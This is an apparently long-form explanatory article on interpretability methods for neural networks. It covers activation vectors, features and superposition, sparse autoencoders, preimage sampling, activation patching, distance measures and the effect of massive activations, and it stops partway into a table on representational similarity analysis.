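# Working out what a neural network's activation vectors represent by comparing many inputs

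## What are activation vectors and features?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of additions and multiplications. People design these steps, and training adjusts the numbers used in them, called weights, until the outputs are good. As the network processes an input, it produces intermediate lists of numbers, called activation vectors, which contain what it has computed about the input so far. Nobody chooses what these numbers represent, but researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have several ways to find out. A simple one is to run many inputs through the network, see which produce similar vectors, and work out what those inputs have in common.

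### One sentence through a transformer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for building large language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a small transformer. It first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "The old bridge was closed." becomes six tokens, one for each of the five words and one for the full stop. The model then replaces each token with a list of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding.

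The six lists pass through 12 layers, one after another, and each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions, so that the list at "bridge" can pick up something from "old". A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it reads. Each adds its result to the list, a rule that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write in one line:

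r(i) = r(i − 1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the list at a given token after layer i, a(i) is what the attention block added, and m(i) is what the MLP added. The starting value, r(0), is the embedding. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at each position into a score for every possible next token.

An activation vector is the list of numbers at one token after one layer, for instance r(6) at "bridge". It is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the activation space of that layer. Our six tokens and 12 layers give 72 such vectors, or 55,296 numbers for a sentence of five words. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the vector at "bridge" can reflect only "The old bridge", while the vector at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence. Each MLP also has an activation vector inside it, a longer list whose entries are the neurons.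 Each neuron computes a weighted sum and passes it through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Networks that process images produce activation vectors from pixels in much the same way.

Suppose the 200th number in the vector at "bridge" is 1.7. In the residual stream, the 200th number usually doesn't measure anything in particular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is because no operation there singles out one coordinate from the rest. Suppose we rotate the whole space, so that every vector h becomes Rh, where R is a rotation matrix. We also change each weight matrix that writes into the stream from W to RW, and each one that reads from it from V to VR⁻¹. Each reading matrix then produces VR⁻¹Rh, which equals Vh, as before. (Transformers also rescale the vectors between steps, which complicates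 the argument a little, but most of that rescaling folds into the neighbouring weights.) The network gives the same output on every input even though the numbers in its vectors have changed, so whatever the 200th coordinate seemed to measure depended on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Neurons inside an MLP are a partial exception. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the axes matter there, and a rotation would change the result. A single neuron can therefore have its own meaning, though training doesn't label it.

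### Directions, projections and cosine similarity

Rotating activation space changes the vectors' coordinates but not their lengths or the angles between them, so researchers look for meaning in directions more than in coordinates. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, usually scaled to length 1. To measure how strongly an activation vector expresses a direction, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products. If the direction has length 1, this sum is the projection of the activation vector onto it.

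Two dimensions are enough to show it. Say that a toy network represents "is about a structure" with the direction u = (0.8, 0.6) and "is in the past tense" with the direction v = (−0.6, 0.8), and that some input produces the activation vector h = (3, 4). Then:

h · u = 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8

h · v = 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × 0.8 = 1.4

The input is strongly about a structure and weakly in the past tense. Neither the 3 nor the 4 shows this by itself, because each coordinate mixes the two properties. For example, the 3 is 4.8 × 0.8 − 1.4 × 0.6. Someone who knows u and v can separate the properties by writing h = 4.8u + 1.4v.

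Projections grow with the length of the activation vector. The vector (6, 8) points the same way as h and has twice the projection onto u. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a|, the length of a, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of h is 5, so its cosine with u is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96 and its cosine with v is 0.28, and (6, 8) has the same two values. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The formula works equally well for two activation vectors from different inputs, though people often subtract the average activation vector from both before they apply it. If a second sentence produced (4, 3), its cosine with h would be 24 / 25, or 0.96.

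All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent properties as directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They cite a good deal of evidence that a single direction is a poor description of some representations, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

### Two senses of "feature"

A feature is what a direction represents, but people use the word in two senses. In one, a feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". In the other, it is a variable that the network uses in its computation. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) look for features in the second sense in *Decomposing Activations into Features*. In their example, an image model processes a picture of a dog, and its activation vector at some layer might be a sum of "dog fur at this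 part of the picture", "patch of grassy texture in this position", "partial dog nose" and other features, possibly including some that people would struggle to understand.

The same thing is often a feature in both senses, but not always. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a network can extract a characteristic of its input that never influences the output. A variable can also matter to the computation without appearing in the input. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. If the city is Dallas, the natural way to reach the answer, Austin, is to first identify the state as Texas, which the question does not mention. They found small sets of neurons that encode this middle step, and they could change the answer by altering those neurons' activations.

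The difference affects what kind of evidence a claim needs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about features on six levels. The lowest-level claim is that the vector carries some statistical information about the feature. The fifth-level claim is that the network uses the feature, and supporting it requires intervening on the feature and observing the behaviour change through the expected pathway. Looking at which inputs produce which vectors can support the lowest-level claim, but it cannot establish the fifth-level claim by itself.

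Many writers also use "feature" for the neuron or direction that does the representing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the two meanings with terms from philosophy, calling the internal item the "vehicle" and what it represents the "content". Using "direction" for the vehicle and "feature" for the content makes the same distinction. The one exception is the standard phrase "sparse autoencoder feature", which normally refers to a learned direction.

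### Why one neuron is not one feature

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input, so working through the neurons one at a time is not enough to identify a network's features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send) and Korean text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a neuron for lipstick and wild boars in another image model, ResNet50. Researchers dispute how far such neurons really mix meanings, and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent mixing in language models to neurons that detect the form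 of a word. *Towards Monosemanticity* still gives a reason to expect some mixing. Suppose a model with a single on-off neuron faces four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in just one of them, the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the error is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

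The most prominent explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the projections onto the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. But if all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, the same as if none were present. The scheme therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur on any one input. It also makes neurons polysemantic, because with more directions than neurons, each neuron has to take part in several. Whether large language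 models work this way is disputed. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether it is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool built on this hypothesis. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

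x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ and the offset b are the same for every input, while the strengths f₁ to fₙ change from one input to the next. The autoencoder's first layer, the encoder, computes the strengths from x with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so that none of them is negative. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to b. Training penalises both the squared difference between this sum and x and the total of the strengths. The penalty on the total pushes most strengths to exactly zero. There are usually many more directions than numbers in the vector. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 directions for GPT-2's vectors of 768 numbers, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) went up to about 34 million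 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The Claude autoencoders used fewer than 300 directions per token on average and accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Training produces each direction only as a list of numbers, so someone still has to find out what it represents.

### A vector that occurred and a direction that recurs

Asking what a vector means can be either of two different questions. One is what an activation vector that actually occurred represents, such as the one at "bridge" after layer 6. Such a vector usually mixes many features. If the numbers for Claude 3 Sonnet are typical, a reasonably full answer could list a couple of hundred of them, including features related to bridges, age, and perhaps the position in the sentence or the kind of text it seems to come from. The same mixture may never occur again.

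Someone may instead want to decode a fixed direction, which belongs to no particular input. Each neuron is a fixed direction, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, and so is each direction that a sparse autoencoder learns. Every input has some projection onto a fixed direction, and the hope is that a single description fits the inputs with large projections. Templeton and colleagues found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. The passages that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge, in contexts ranging from travel advice to its colour. Pictures of the bridge also activated it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

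We interpret the vector at "bridge" by finding other inputs whose vectors are close to it, whereas we interpret a fixed direction by ranking inputs according to their vectors' projections onto it.

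## How does comparing inputs reveal what a vector encodes?

When a language model reads the sentence "John is on leave today.", each of its layers produces an activation vector at the full stop. To find out what one of these vectors encodes, we can change "John" to "Mary", or keep "John" and change the rest of the sentence, and measure how far the vector moves each time.

### The procedure

1. Choose a vector to interpret, called the query vector. It comes from one place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 6, and from one position in one input.
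2. Run many other inputs through the network and record the vectors they produce at the same place.
3. Keep the inputs whose vectors lie close to the query vector.
4. Look for what these inputs have in common and for what varies freely among them.
5. Use this to guess what the vector encodes. Then write new inputs that have or lack the property, and check which ones land close.

Suppose the sentences whose vectors are close to our query all have John as their subject, such as "John has a cute dog." and "John missed the train.", but otherwise differ. We might guess that the vector encodes "the subject is John". If so, the vector for "The dog bit John." should be far away, because John isn't the subject there. If it is close, the vector probably encodes only that the sentence mentions John.

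*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) explains the logic with a similar example. If the vector stays the same when everything except the subject changes, a later layer that receives it gets the same input for all those sentences. The vector therefore carries only information that the sentences share. So a vector encodes a property if and only if changing that property changes the vector. Which properties are encoded can differ from place to place in the same network. At one layer, the sentences whose vectors are closest to our query's might all be about people on leave, and at another they might all be about John.

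### Why one comparison is not enough

Linguists call two sentences that differ in a single respect a minimal pair. Each half of the logic needs its own comparison. If we know only that "John has a cute dog." lands close to the query, it is tempting to conclude that the vector encodes John, but perhaps every sentence lands close. If we know only that "Mary is on leave today." lands far away, the vector might encode the name, the subject's sex or the exact wording. The two results together are much more informative:

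| "Mary is on leave today." | "John has a cute dog." | What the vector encodes |
|---|---|---|
| far | close | something about the subject |
| close | far | something about being on leave |
| far | far | something about both |
| close | close | neither |

The first row still leaves a choice between the name and the sex, which "Peter is on leave today." would settle.

Minimal pairs also allow a more direct measurement. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, ran 150,000 pairs in English, Chinese and Russian through 104 language models. Each pair had a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "The dog barks" and "The dog bark". The researchers subtracted one sentence's activation vector from the other's to cancel whatever the two sentences share and leave the grammatical difference. In English and Chinese,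 these difference vectors were much more alike for two pairs that break the same specific rule than for two pairs that break different rules. The gap roughly halved with each step to a broader category of grammar. Difference vectors were also slightly more alike when the sentences had similar meanings, so a single pair does not completely isolate the grammatical property.

### Looking up the nearest neighbours

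The simplest version of the method, which looks up the inputs with the nearest vectors, became known through image networks. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. Its last hidden layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers. For each of five test images, they found the six training images whose vectors were nearest. The images retrieved for dogs and elephants showed the same kind of animal in a variety of poses, and were generally not close to the originals pixel by pixel. This suggests that the layer encodes the kind of animal much more strongly than its pose or the individual pixels. They presented this as an illustration and did not test it with new images.

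*Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) describes the same kind of lookup in a language model. Older methods gave each word one fixed vector, so "play" had a single list of neighbours. A language model gives "play" a different vector in each sentence, and the neighbours of each vector are words in other sentences. The researchers tested whether these vectors encode word sense by giving each word the sense of its nearest neighbour in a collection of sentences labelled with word senses.

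### The preimage

Looking up the six nearest images leaves open how near they have to be. Huang and colleagues set a limit on the distance instead. They define the preimage of a query vector z as

B = { x ∈ X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

where X is the set of possible inputs, f(x) is the vector that input x produces at the chosen place, D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold. In words, the preimage is the set of all inputs whose vectors lie within ε of the query. For their small networks they use the length of the difference between the two vectors divided by the length of the query:

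D(f(x), z) = |f(x) − z| / |z|

If z is (3, 4), which has length 5, then dividing each vector's distance from z by that length gives 0.4 / 5 = 0.08 for (3, 4.4) and about 0.28 for (4, 3). A threshold of 0.1 includes (3, 4.4) and excludes (4, 3).

The threshold has to be above zero because different inputs almost never produce exactly the same vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers, different prompts give different vectors at the last token with probability one. The researchers also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts in several language models, about 5 billion pairs for each, and found no two identical. With ε = 0, the preimage contains only the query input, and we would have to say that the vector encodes every detail of it. That is true in a sense, and the same researchers recovered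 prompts word for word from a model's vectors, but it doesn't tell us which details matter to the network's computation.

Huang and colleagues argue that later layers can read a property more easily if it moves the vector a long way. A later layer computes weighted sums of the vector's entries, and a tiny change in the vector usually makes only a tiny change in those sums. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) provides some independent evidence. When researchers moved gradually from one activation vector to another after the first layer, the model's output hardly changed within large regions of the space and then changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Near a boundary, though, even a small change matters, so distance is only a rough guide to what the network can use.

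The threshold determines how precise the description is. One network Huang and colleagues studied is a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. For one of its vectors, from the input 550 + 737, the nearest inputs all have 5 and 7 as their hundreds digits, in that order. At a distance of 0.009, inputs with 7 first and 5 second appear. From 0.073 to 0.13, the inputs have only one of the two hundreds digits, the 5. A larger threshold gives a vaguer description that is still consistent with the more precise one.

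Looking only at the nearest few inputs can be misleading. For another vector in the same network, taken from the plus sign in 982 + 347, the closest inputs start with 986, 985, 989 and 987, so the vector seems to encode the first two digits, 9 and 8. But no two inputs produce vectors more than 0.0184 apart at this place, so any threshold above that includes every possible addition. When the researchers replaced the vector with its average over many inputs, the network's output barely changed. Every vector has nearest neighbours, and they often have something in common, so we also need to see how far away the other inputs are.

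### Sampling the preimage with a decoder

Nobody can list all the long inputs that produce a given vector, because the number of possible inputs to check grows exponentially with length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. A search through a fixed collection of text covers only a tiny fraction of them and may miss the most revealing ones.

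Huang and colleagues instead train a second network, the decoder, to generate inputs that belong to the preimage. They first run many inputs through the network they want to interpret and save the vectors. The decoder, a two-layer transformer in most of their cases, then learns to reconstruct each input from its vector. Because it is trained to recover the exact input, its samples tend to be too similar to the query. The researchers make the samples more varied by adding random noise to the query vector and by raising the temperature, which makes the decoder choose less likely tokens more often.

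The decoder may write inputs that don't belong to the preimage, but these are easy to catch because the researchers run every sample through the original network and measure its distance from the query vector. A more serious mistake is to systematically leave out inputs that do belong. If the decoder never wrote sentences about Mary, for example, the samples might all be about John, and we would wrongly conclude that the vector encodes John. The addition task has only 810,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could calculate how likely the decoder was to write each one. For eight randomly chosen query vectors, they found no input inside the threshold with an unusually low probability. For other tasks, they wrote counterexamples by hand, meaning inputs that would disprove their guess if they fell inside the preimage, and none did. This is good evidence for the addition decoder, but weaker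 evidence for tasks with ordinary text, where people have to think of the right counterexamples.

### A network that counts letters

A clear example is a transformer that Huang and colleagues trained to count letters. It receives a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and has to answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. Each string contains three different letters, each occurring one to nine times. The researchers generated 1.56 million strings and trained the network on three quarters of them. It answered correctly on 99.53% of the rest.

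The network has two layers, each with one attention head. A head is the part of an attention block that copies information from some positions to others, and it "attends to" the positions it copies from most. In the first layer, the head at the letter after the bar attends to earlier copies of that letter, which suggests that the counting happens there. But the attention pattern does not show whether the head copies the letter's identity, its positions, its count or some combination.

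Huang and colleagues took a string that asks about "g", which occurs three times, and used a threshold of 0.1 to look at the preimage at three places.

Before the first layer's MLP, the vector at the letter after the bar clearly encodes the letter, since that letter is "g" in every sample. It encodes the count only vaguely, because strings with four g's are also in the preimage, and two of them are closer to the query than a string with three.

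After the MLP, only strings with three g's are left in the preimage. In a second example, the string had seven a's. Before the MLP, samples with seven a's and samples with eight were both at a distance of about 0.065. After it, the samples with seven a's were within 0.016, and the nearest sample with a different count was at 0.158. The MLP's only input is the vector at its own position, so it cannot have added information about the string, but it made the count easier for later layers to read.

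In the second layer, the colon attends to the letter after the bar, and the head copies a vector to the colon. In that vector's preimage, the count is still three, but the letter can now be "c", "m" or another one. The answer depends only on the count, and most of the information about the letter is gone. Some remains, because for a string with five m's, the letter after the bar is "m" or "t" in every sample within 0.035, and other letters appear only beyond that distance.

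This suggests that the first layer counts the letter and the second moves the result to the colon, where the network gives its answer.

### Checking the result with activation patching

The preimages show that the count is available at these places, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues used activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another run to see whether the output changes.

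*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". We run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Then we run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one activation with the saved one from the same position in the network. If the model's preference shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark, and the model uses it. We repeat this for each activation we want to study.

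The two prompts are a minimal pair, and the difference between them determines what the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question. If we used "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, we would find where the model represents the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate the part of the model that determines which fact about the Colosseum it recalls.

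When overwriting an activation has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. According to *PatchLens* (2026), it means that the relevant information was somewhere else, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that models often have backups. If two components can each produce "Rome" on their own, overwriting one changes nothing, even though it carried the information. They recommend distinguishing between two experiments. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary.

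In the counting network, Huang and colleagues made each pair of inputs by changing one letter before the bar to change the correct answer. They then patched the outputs of the attention heads one after another, keeping earlier patches in place. Patching the first layer's output at the letter after the bar accounted for the entire change in the answer, and adding the patch to the second layer's output at the colon had almost no further effect. When they patched at the colon first, that patch accounted for the entire change, and the first-layer patch added nothing. The count therefore travels along a single path from the letter to the colon, as the preimages had suggested.

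A minimal pair isolates the effect of the property it changes, but it can't show whether the network also uses the properties it keeps fixed. Longer strings tend to contain more copies of each letter, so a network can make a rough guess at the count from length alone. The first experiment could not have detected this because changing one letter leaves the length the same. When the researchers paired each string with a random one, which could differ in every respect, they found that the network also uses position in the string and a few other rough cues. Most strings in the preimages at the colon were also similar in length to the query.

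### Completing names and adding numbers

Huang and colleagues next studied the smallest version of GPT-2 on a task in which the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified 26 attention heads that contribute to this, and had worked out what each one does through a series of specially designed experiments. Huang and colleagues examined the preimages of the same heads' outputs, using cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) and a threshold of 0.1.

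For one head, Justin was the recipient in every sample in the preimage while the other details varied, so the head copies the recipient's name. For another head, the names varied but the giver always came first in the opening clause, so that head encodes the order of the two people rather than who they are. Wang and colleagues had needed several sets of altered sentences to separate names from positions, whereas the preimages showed the difference directly.

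The two methods agreed on 23 of the 26 heads. For two of the others, Wang and colleagues had suggested that the head copies the position of a repeated name, but the preimages indicate that it copies the name itself. The third seemed to encode almost nothing, possibly because it detects whether a sentence has this two-person pattern. The decoder had learned only from sentences with the pattern, so every sample had it. Without samples that varied in this respect, the comparison could not show whether a sentence lacking the pattern would have changed the vector.

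The addition network has two layers with four heads each and gets 98.01% of its test sums right. The first digit of the answer depends on the hundreds digits and on whether the tens carry over. At the equals sign, three of the first layer's heads encode the hundreds digits, and swapping these digits between the two numbers hardly changes their vectors. The fourth head encodes the tens digits. One of its vectors contains information about a digit the head barely attended to, which shows why preimages can be more informative than attention patterns. The head attended almost entirely to a single 8 in the tens place, yet in every sample in the preimage the other tens digit was at least 4. When the researchers tried sums with a smaller digit there, the resulting vectors were far from the original because the head attended to different positions.

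The preimages also explain the network's mistakes. None of the vectors reliably transmits information from the ones place to the first digit of the answer. This matters only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9, because only then can a carry from the ones place reach the hundreds. All of the network's errors occur in these sums, which make up a tenth of all additions. The network gets about 80% of these sums right, so its overall error rate should be about 2%, which matches its test accuracy. The researchers confirmed the main paths by activation patching here too.

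### Larger models

Huang and colleagues demonstrated the method on small purpose-built networks and on GPT-2, including the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, its largest version. For GPT-2 XL, they used a much bigger decoder and studied only 25 attention heads while the model completed factual statements. This decoder was less reliable, with an average of 36% of its samples falling inside the preimage during training, compared with 89% for addition. The researchers raised the distance threshold to 0.25 because the decoder often produced too few samples within a smaller distance.

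Some of the results were still informative. One vector appeared to encode "related to Canada". Its preimage included York University, which is in Toronto, and excluded the University of York, which is in England. It also included "U of York". This was correct, though it looked like a mistake by the method, because the model confuses the two universities when given the abbreviation. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "U of York is located in", its second most likely continuation, after "the", was "Toronto". For "University of York is located in", "Toronto" was not among the top twelve.

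In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, two of the same researchers, Huang and Hahn (2025), later used a search instead of a decoder. They saved about a million GPT-2 vectors and looked for those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the query. This is easier to set up, but it can only find inputs that are already in the collection. Because the preimage of a whole vector shows mainly its dominant features, they also divided the activation space into several smaller spaces at right angles to each other and compared the vectors within each one separately. For a vector at the word "a", the neighbours in one of these spaces all had "a" as the current word. In another they all had "under" as the previous word, in a third they were all at about the 118th position in the text, and in a fourth they all came from passages about licences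 and permission.

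## How is the similarity of two vectors measured and explained?

Huang and colleagues used one distance measure for their small networks and another for GPT-2. The choice matters because the inputs nearest to the query under one measure may not be the nearest under another. Any measure can also be misleading if a few directions in the space dominate the result.

### Three measures of distance

The table shows how far the query vector (3, 4) is from (6, 8) and from (4, 3) under three measures. These are plain Euclidean distance (the length of the difference between two vectors), normalised Euclidean distance and cosine distance.

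| Measure | Distance to (6, 8) | Distance to (4, 3) | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5 | 1.41 | anything added equally to both vectors |
| Normalised Euclidean | 1 | 0.28 | the overall scale of the layer |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.04 | the length of each vector |

The vector (4, 3) is much closer to the query than (6, 8) by Euclidean distance, but (6, 8) is a perfect match by cosine distance because it differs from the query only in length.

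Euclidean distances are hard to compare between layers, because vectors are much longer at some layers than at others. A distance of 5 could be small at one layer and large at another. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the distance by the query vector's length. The result depends on which vector is the query. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart, so the result is 1 if (3, 4) is the query and 0.5 if (6, 8) is.

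Cosine distance fits the hypothesis that features are directions. If one input expresses the same features as another in the same proportions, but twice as strongly, the cosine distance between their vectors is zero. This is a drawback when we want to know how strong a feature is. For the name-completion task in GPT-2, Huang and colleagues found that Euclidean and cosine distance gave similar results, though they preferred cosine. If we first scale every vector to length 1, both measures put the neighbours in the same order, because |a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

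All three measures weight every direction in the space equally. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and it can be serious in large language models.

### The offset that vectors share

Vectors in the residual stream usually share a large offset, meaning that they all lie far from the origin on the same side. As Rumbelow (2026) explains in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, this makes the cosine similarity between almost any two of them high. Suppose that two inputs produce the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is

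(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (√101 × √101) = 99 / 101 = 0.98

and it looks as if the network represents the two inputs in nearly the same way. But if the average vector over a large sample of text is (10, 0), the 10 tells us nothing about either input in particular. Centring subtracts the average and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. In the only respect in which these vectors differ from the average, they are opposites.

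The average has to come from many inputs, because centring two different vectors on their own average makes them exact opposites. The choice of inputs also matters. If we average over French legal texts, centring removes whatever those texts have in common, including the fact that they are French. Centring can change which pairs count as the most similar, so we should report how we obtained the average.

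In real models the offset can be very large. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. It was 0.89 in the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.98 in one layer of XLNet, another language model. In Word2Vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, it was 0.13. A cosine similarity of 0.9 would therefore be unusually high in Word2Vec but about average for a random pair in the last layer of GPT-2.

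Centring doesn't change Euclidean distance, because the offset cancels when we subtract one vector from the other. It does change normalised Euclidean distance, which depends on the length of the query. For example, the normalised distance from (10, 1) to (10, −1) is about 0.2 before centring and 2 after it.

### A few very large values

Centring works well if the offset is about the same for every input, but it often varies because a few coordinates have values that are very large and differ greatly from one token to the next. Timkey and van Schijndel found such coordinates in all four transformers they tested (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. Each model's vectors have 768 coordinates, but in the last layer of GPT-2, three contributed 97% of the average cosine similarity.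 In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. One coordinate in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

Centring removes the effect of a coordinate that is always 180. To test whether these coordinates also determine which pairs are more similar than others, the researchers deleted the coordinate that contributed most to similarity and recalculated the similarity of every pair. In BERT's second-to-last layer, the new similarities accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. The pairs that had looked similar were mostly not the most similar pairs when measured on the other 767 coordinates.

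The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were generally not the ones that changed the models' predictions most when the researchers set one coordinate at a time to zero. They were strongly correlated with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, so someone who looked up nearest neighbours might have concluded that the vectors encode little else. The researchers corrected for this by standardising each coordinate, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarity then agreed better with people's judgments of how similar words are, including in the later layers, where the agreement had seemed to get much worse.

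Those models are old and small, but newer ones have the same problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Massive activations are extremely large values that early layers write into a few coordinates at a few tokens, and they cause attention heads in later layers to attend to those tokens. Delisle and Tan centred the vectors from a middle layer of each model and found their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. This direction accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

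Delisle and Tan studied how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activation vectors, and did not test nearest-neighbour lookups. But the average squared Euclidean distance between two randomly chosen vectors is exactly twice their total variance, and the same is true along any single direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one direction out of 3,584 has 99.9% of the variance, so it also accounts for 99.9% of the average squared distance.

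A small example shows why centring is not enough. Suppose three vectors, already centred, are (30, 1), (30, −1) and (−2, 1), and the first coordinate contains a massive activation at some tokens but not others. The cosine similarity is 0.998 between the first and second vectors and −0.88 between the first and third. If we delete the first coordinate, the first and third vectors become identical and the first and second become opposites.

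One remedy is to leave out the tokens responsible. Excluding the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has massive activations at other tokens too. A more general remedy is to remove the direction itself. If v is the dominant direction, scaled to length 1, we replace each centred vector x with

x − (v · x)v

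and compare what is left. This doesn't alter the network, which needs its massive activations, because we change only our copies of the vectors. Unlike standardising, it also doesn't depend on the choice of axes. It isn't necessary at every layer. In Pythia 1.4B, the dominant direction accounted for 93% to 94% of the variance at two earlier layers but only 11% at the last one.

### How close is close enough?

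Even with a good similarity measure, we have to decide how near a vector must be to count as a neighbour. If the threshold is too tight, the neighbours are near-copies of the query, and we can't tell which of their many shared properties the vector encodes. If it is too loose, the neighbours have nothing in common.

At intermediate thresholds, loosening the threshold makes the description vaguer, as it did for 550 + 737 in the addition network. It can also bring out a different kind of property, as Huang and colleagues show with another vector from that network, produced by 920 + 878 at the first digit of the answer. Within a distance of 0.016, every sample has 9 and 8 as its hundreds digits and 2 and 7 as its tens digits, though the two numbers may swap digits. From about 0.03, sums such as 966 + 831 and 942 + 851 appear, whose tens digits are no longer 2 and 7 but still add up to 9. At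 still larger distances, the hundreds digits add up to roughly 17 and the tens digits to roughly 9.

Huang and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the samples had something coherent in common. This is a reasonable way to form a guess, but someone who tries enough thresholds can often find one that gives a tidy description by chance. It is safer to report what the neighbours share at several thresholds. Rumbelow's method, exemplar partitioning, sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the distances between sampled vectors, so that it reflects how far apart inputs usually are.

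### Testing an explanation on every pair

Looking at neighbours produces a guess about what makes vectors similar, and representational similarity analysis tests that guess on every pair of inputs. The method comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* to compare brain activity with computer models. Nobody knows which unit in a model corresponds to which neuron in a brain, so instead of matching them, they calculated the distance between every two activity patterns within the brain, did the same within the model, and compared the two tables of distances.

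One of the tables can also come from a hypothesis. We work out what distances the hypothesis predicts and compare them with the measured ones, as described in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014). Suppose text A is in French and about sport, B is in French and about law, C is in English and about sport, and D is in English and about law. If the vectors encode only language, texts in the same language should be close together, which we write as 0, and texts in different languages should be far apart, which we write as 1. If the vectors encode only topic, pairs on the same topic should get 0 and pairs on different topics should get 1.

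| Pair | Measured distance | Language hypothesis | Topic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
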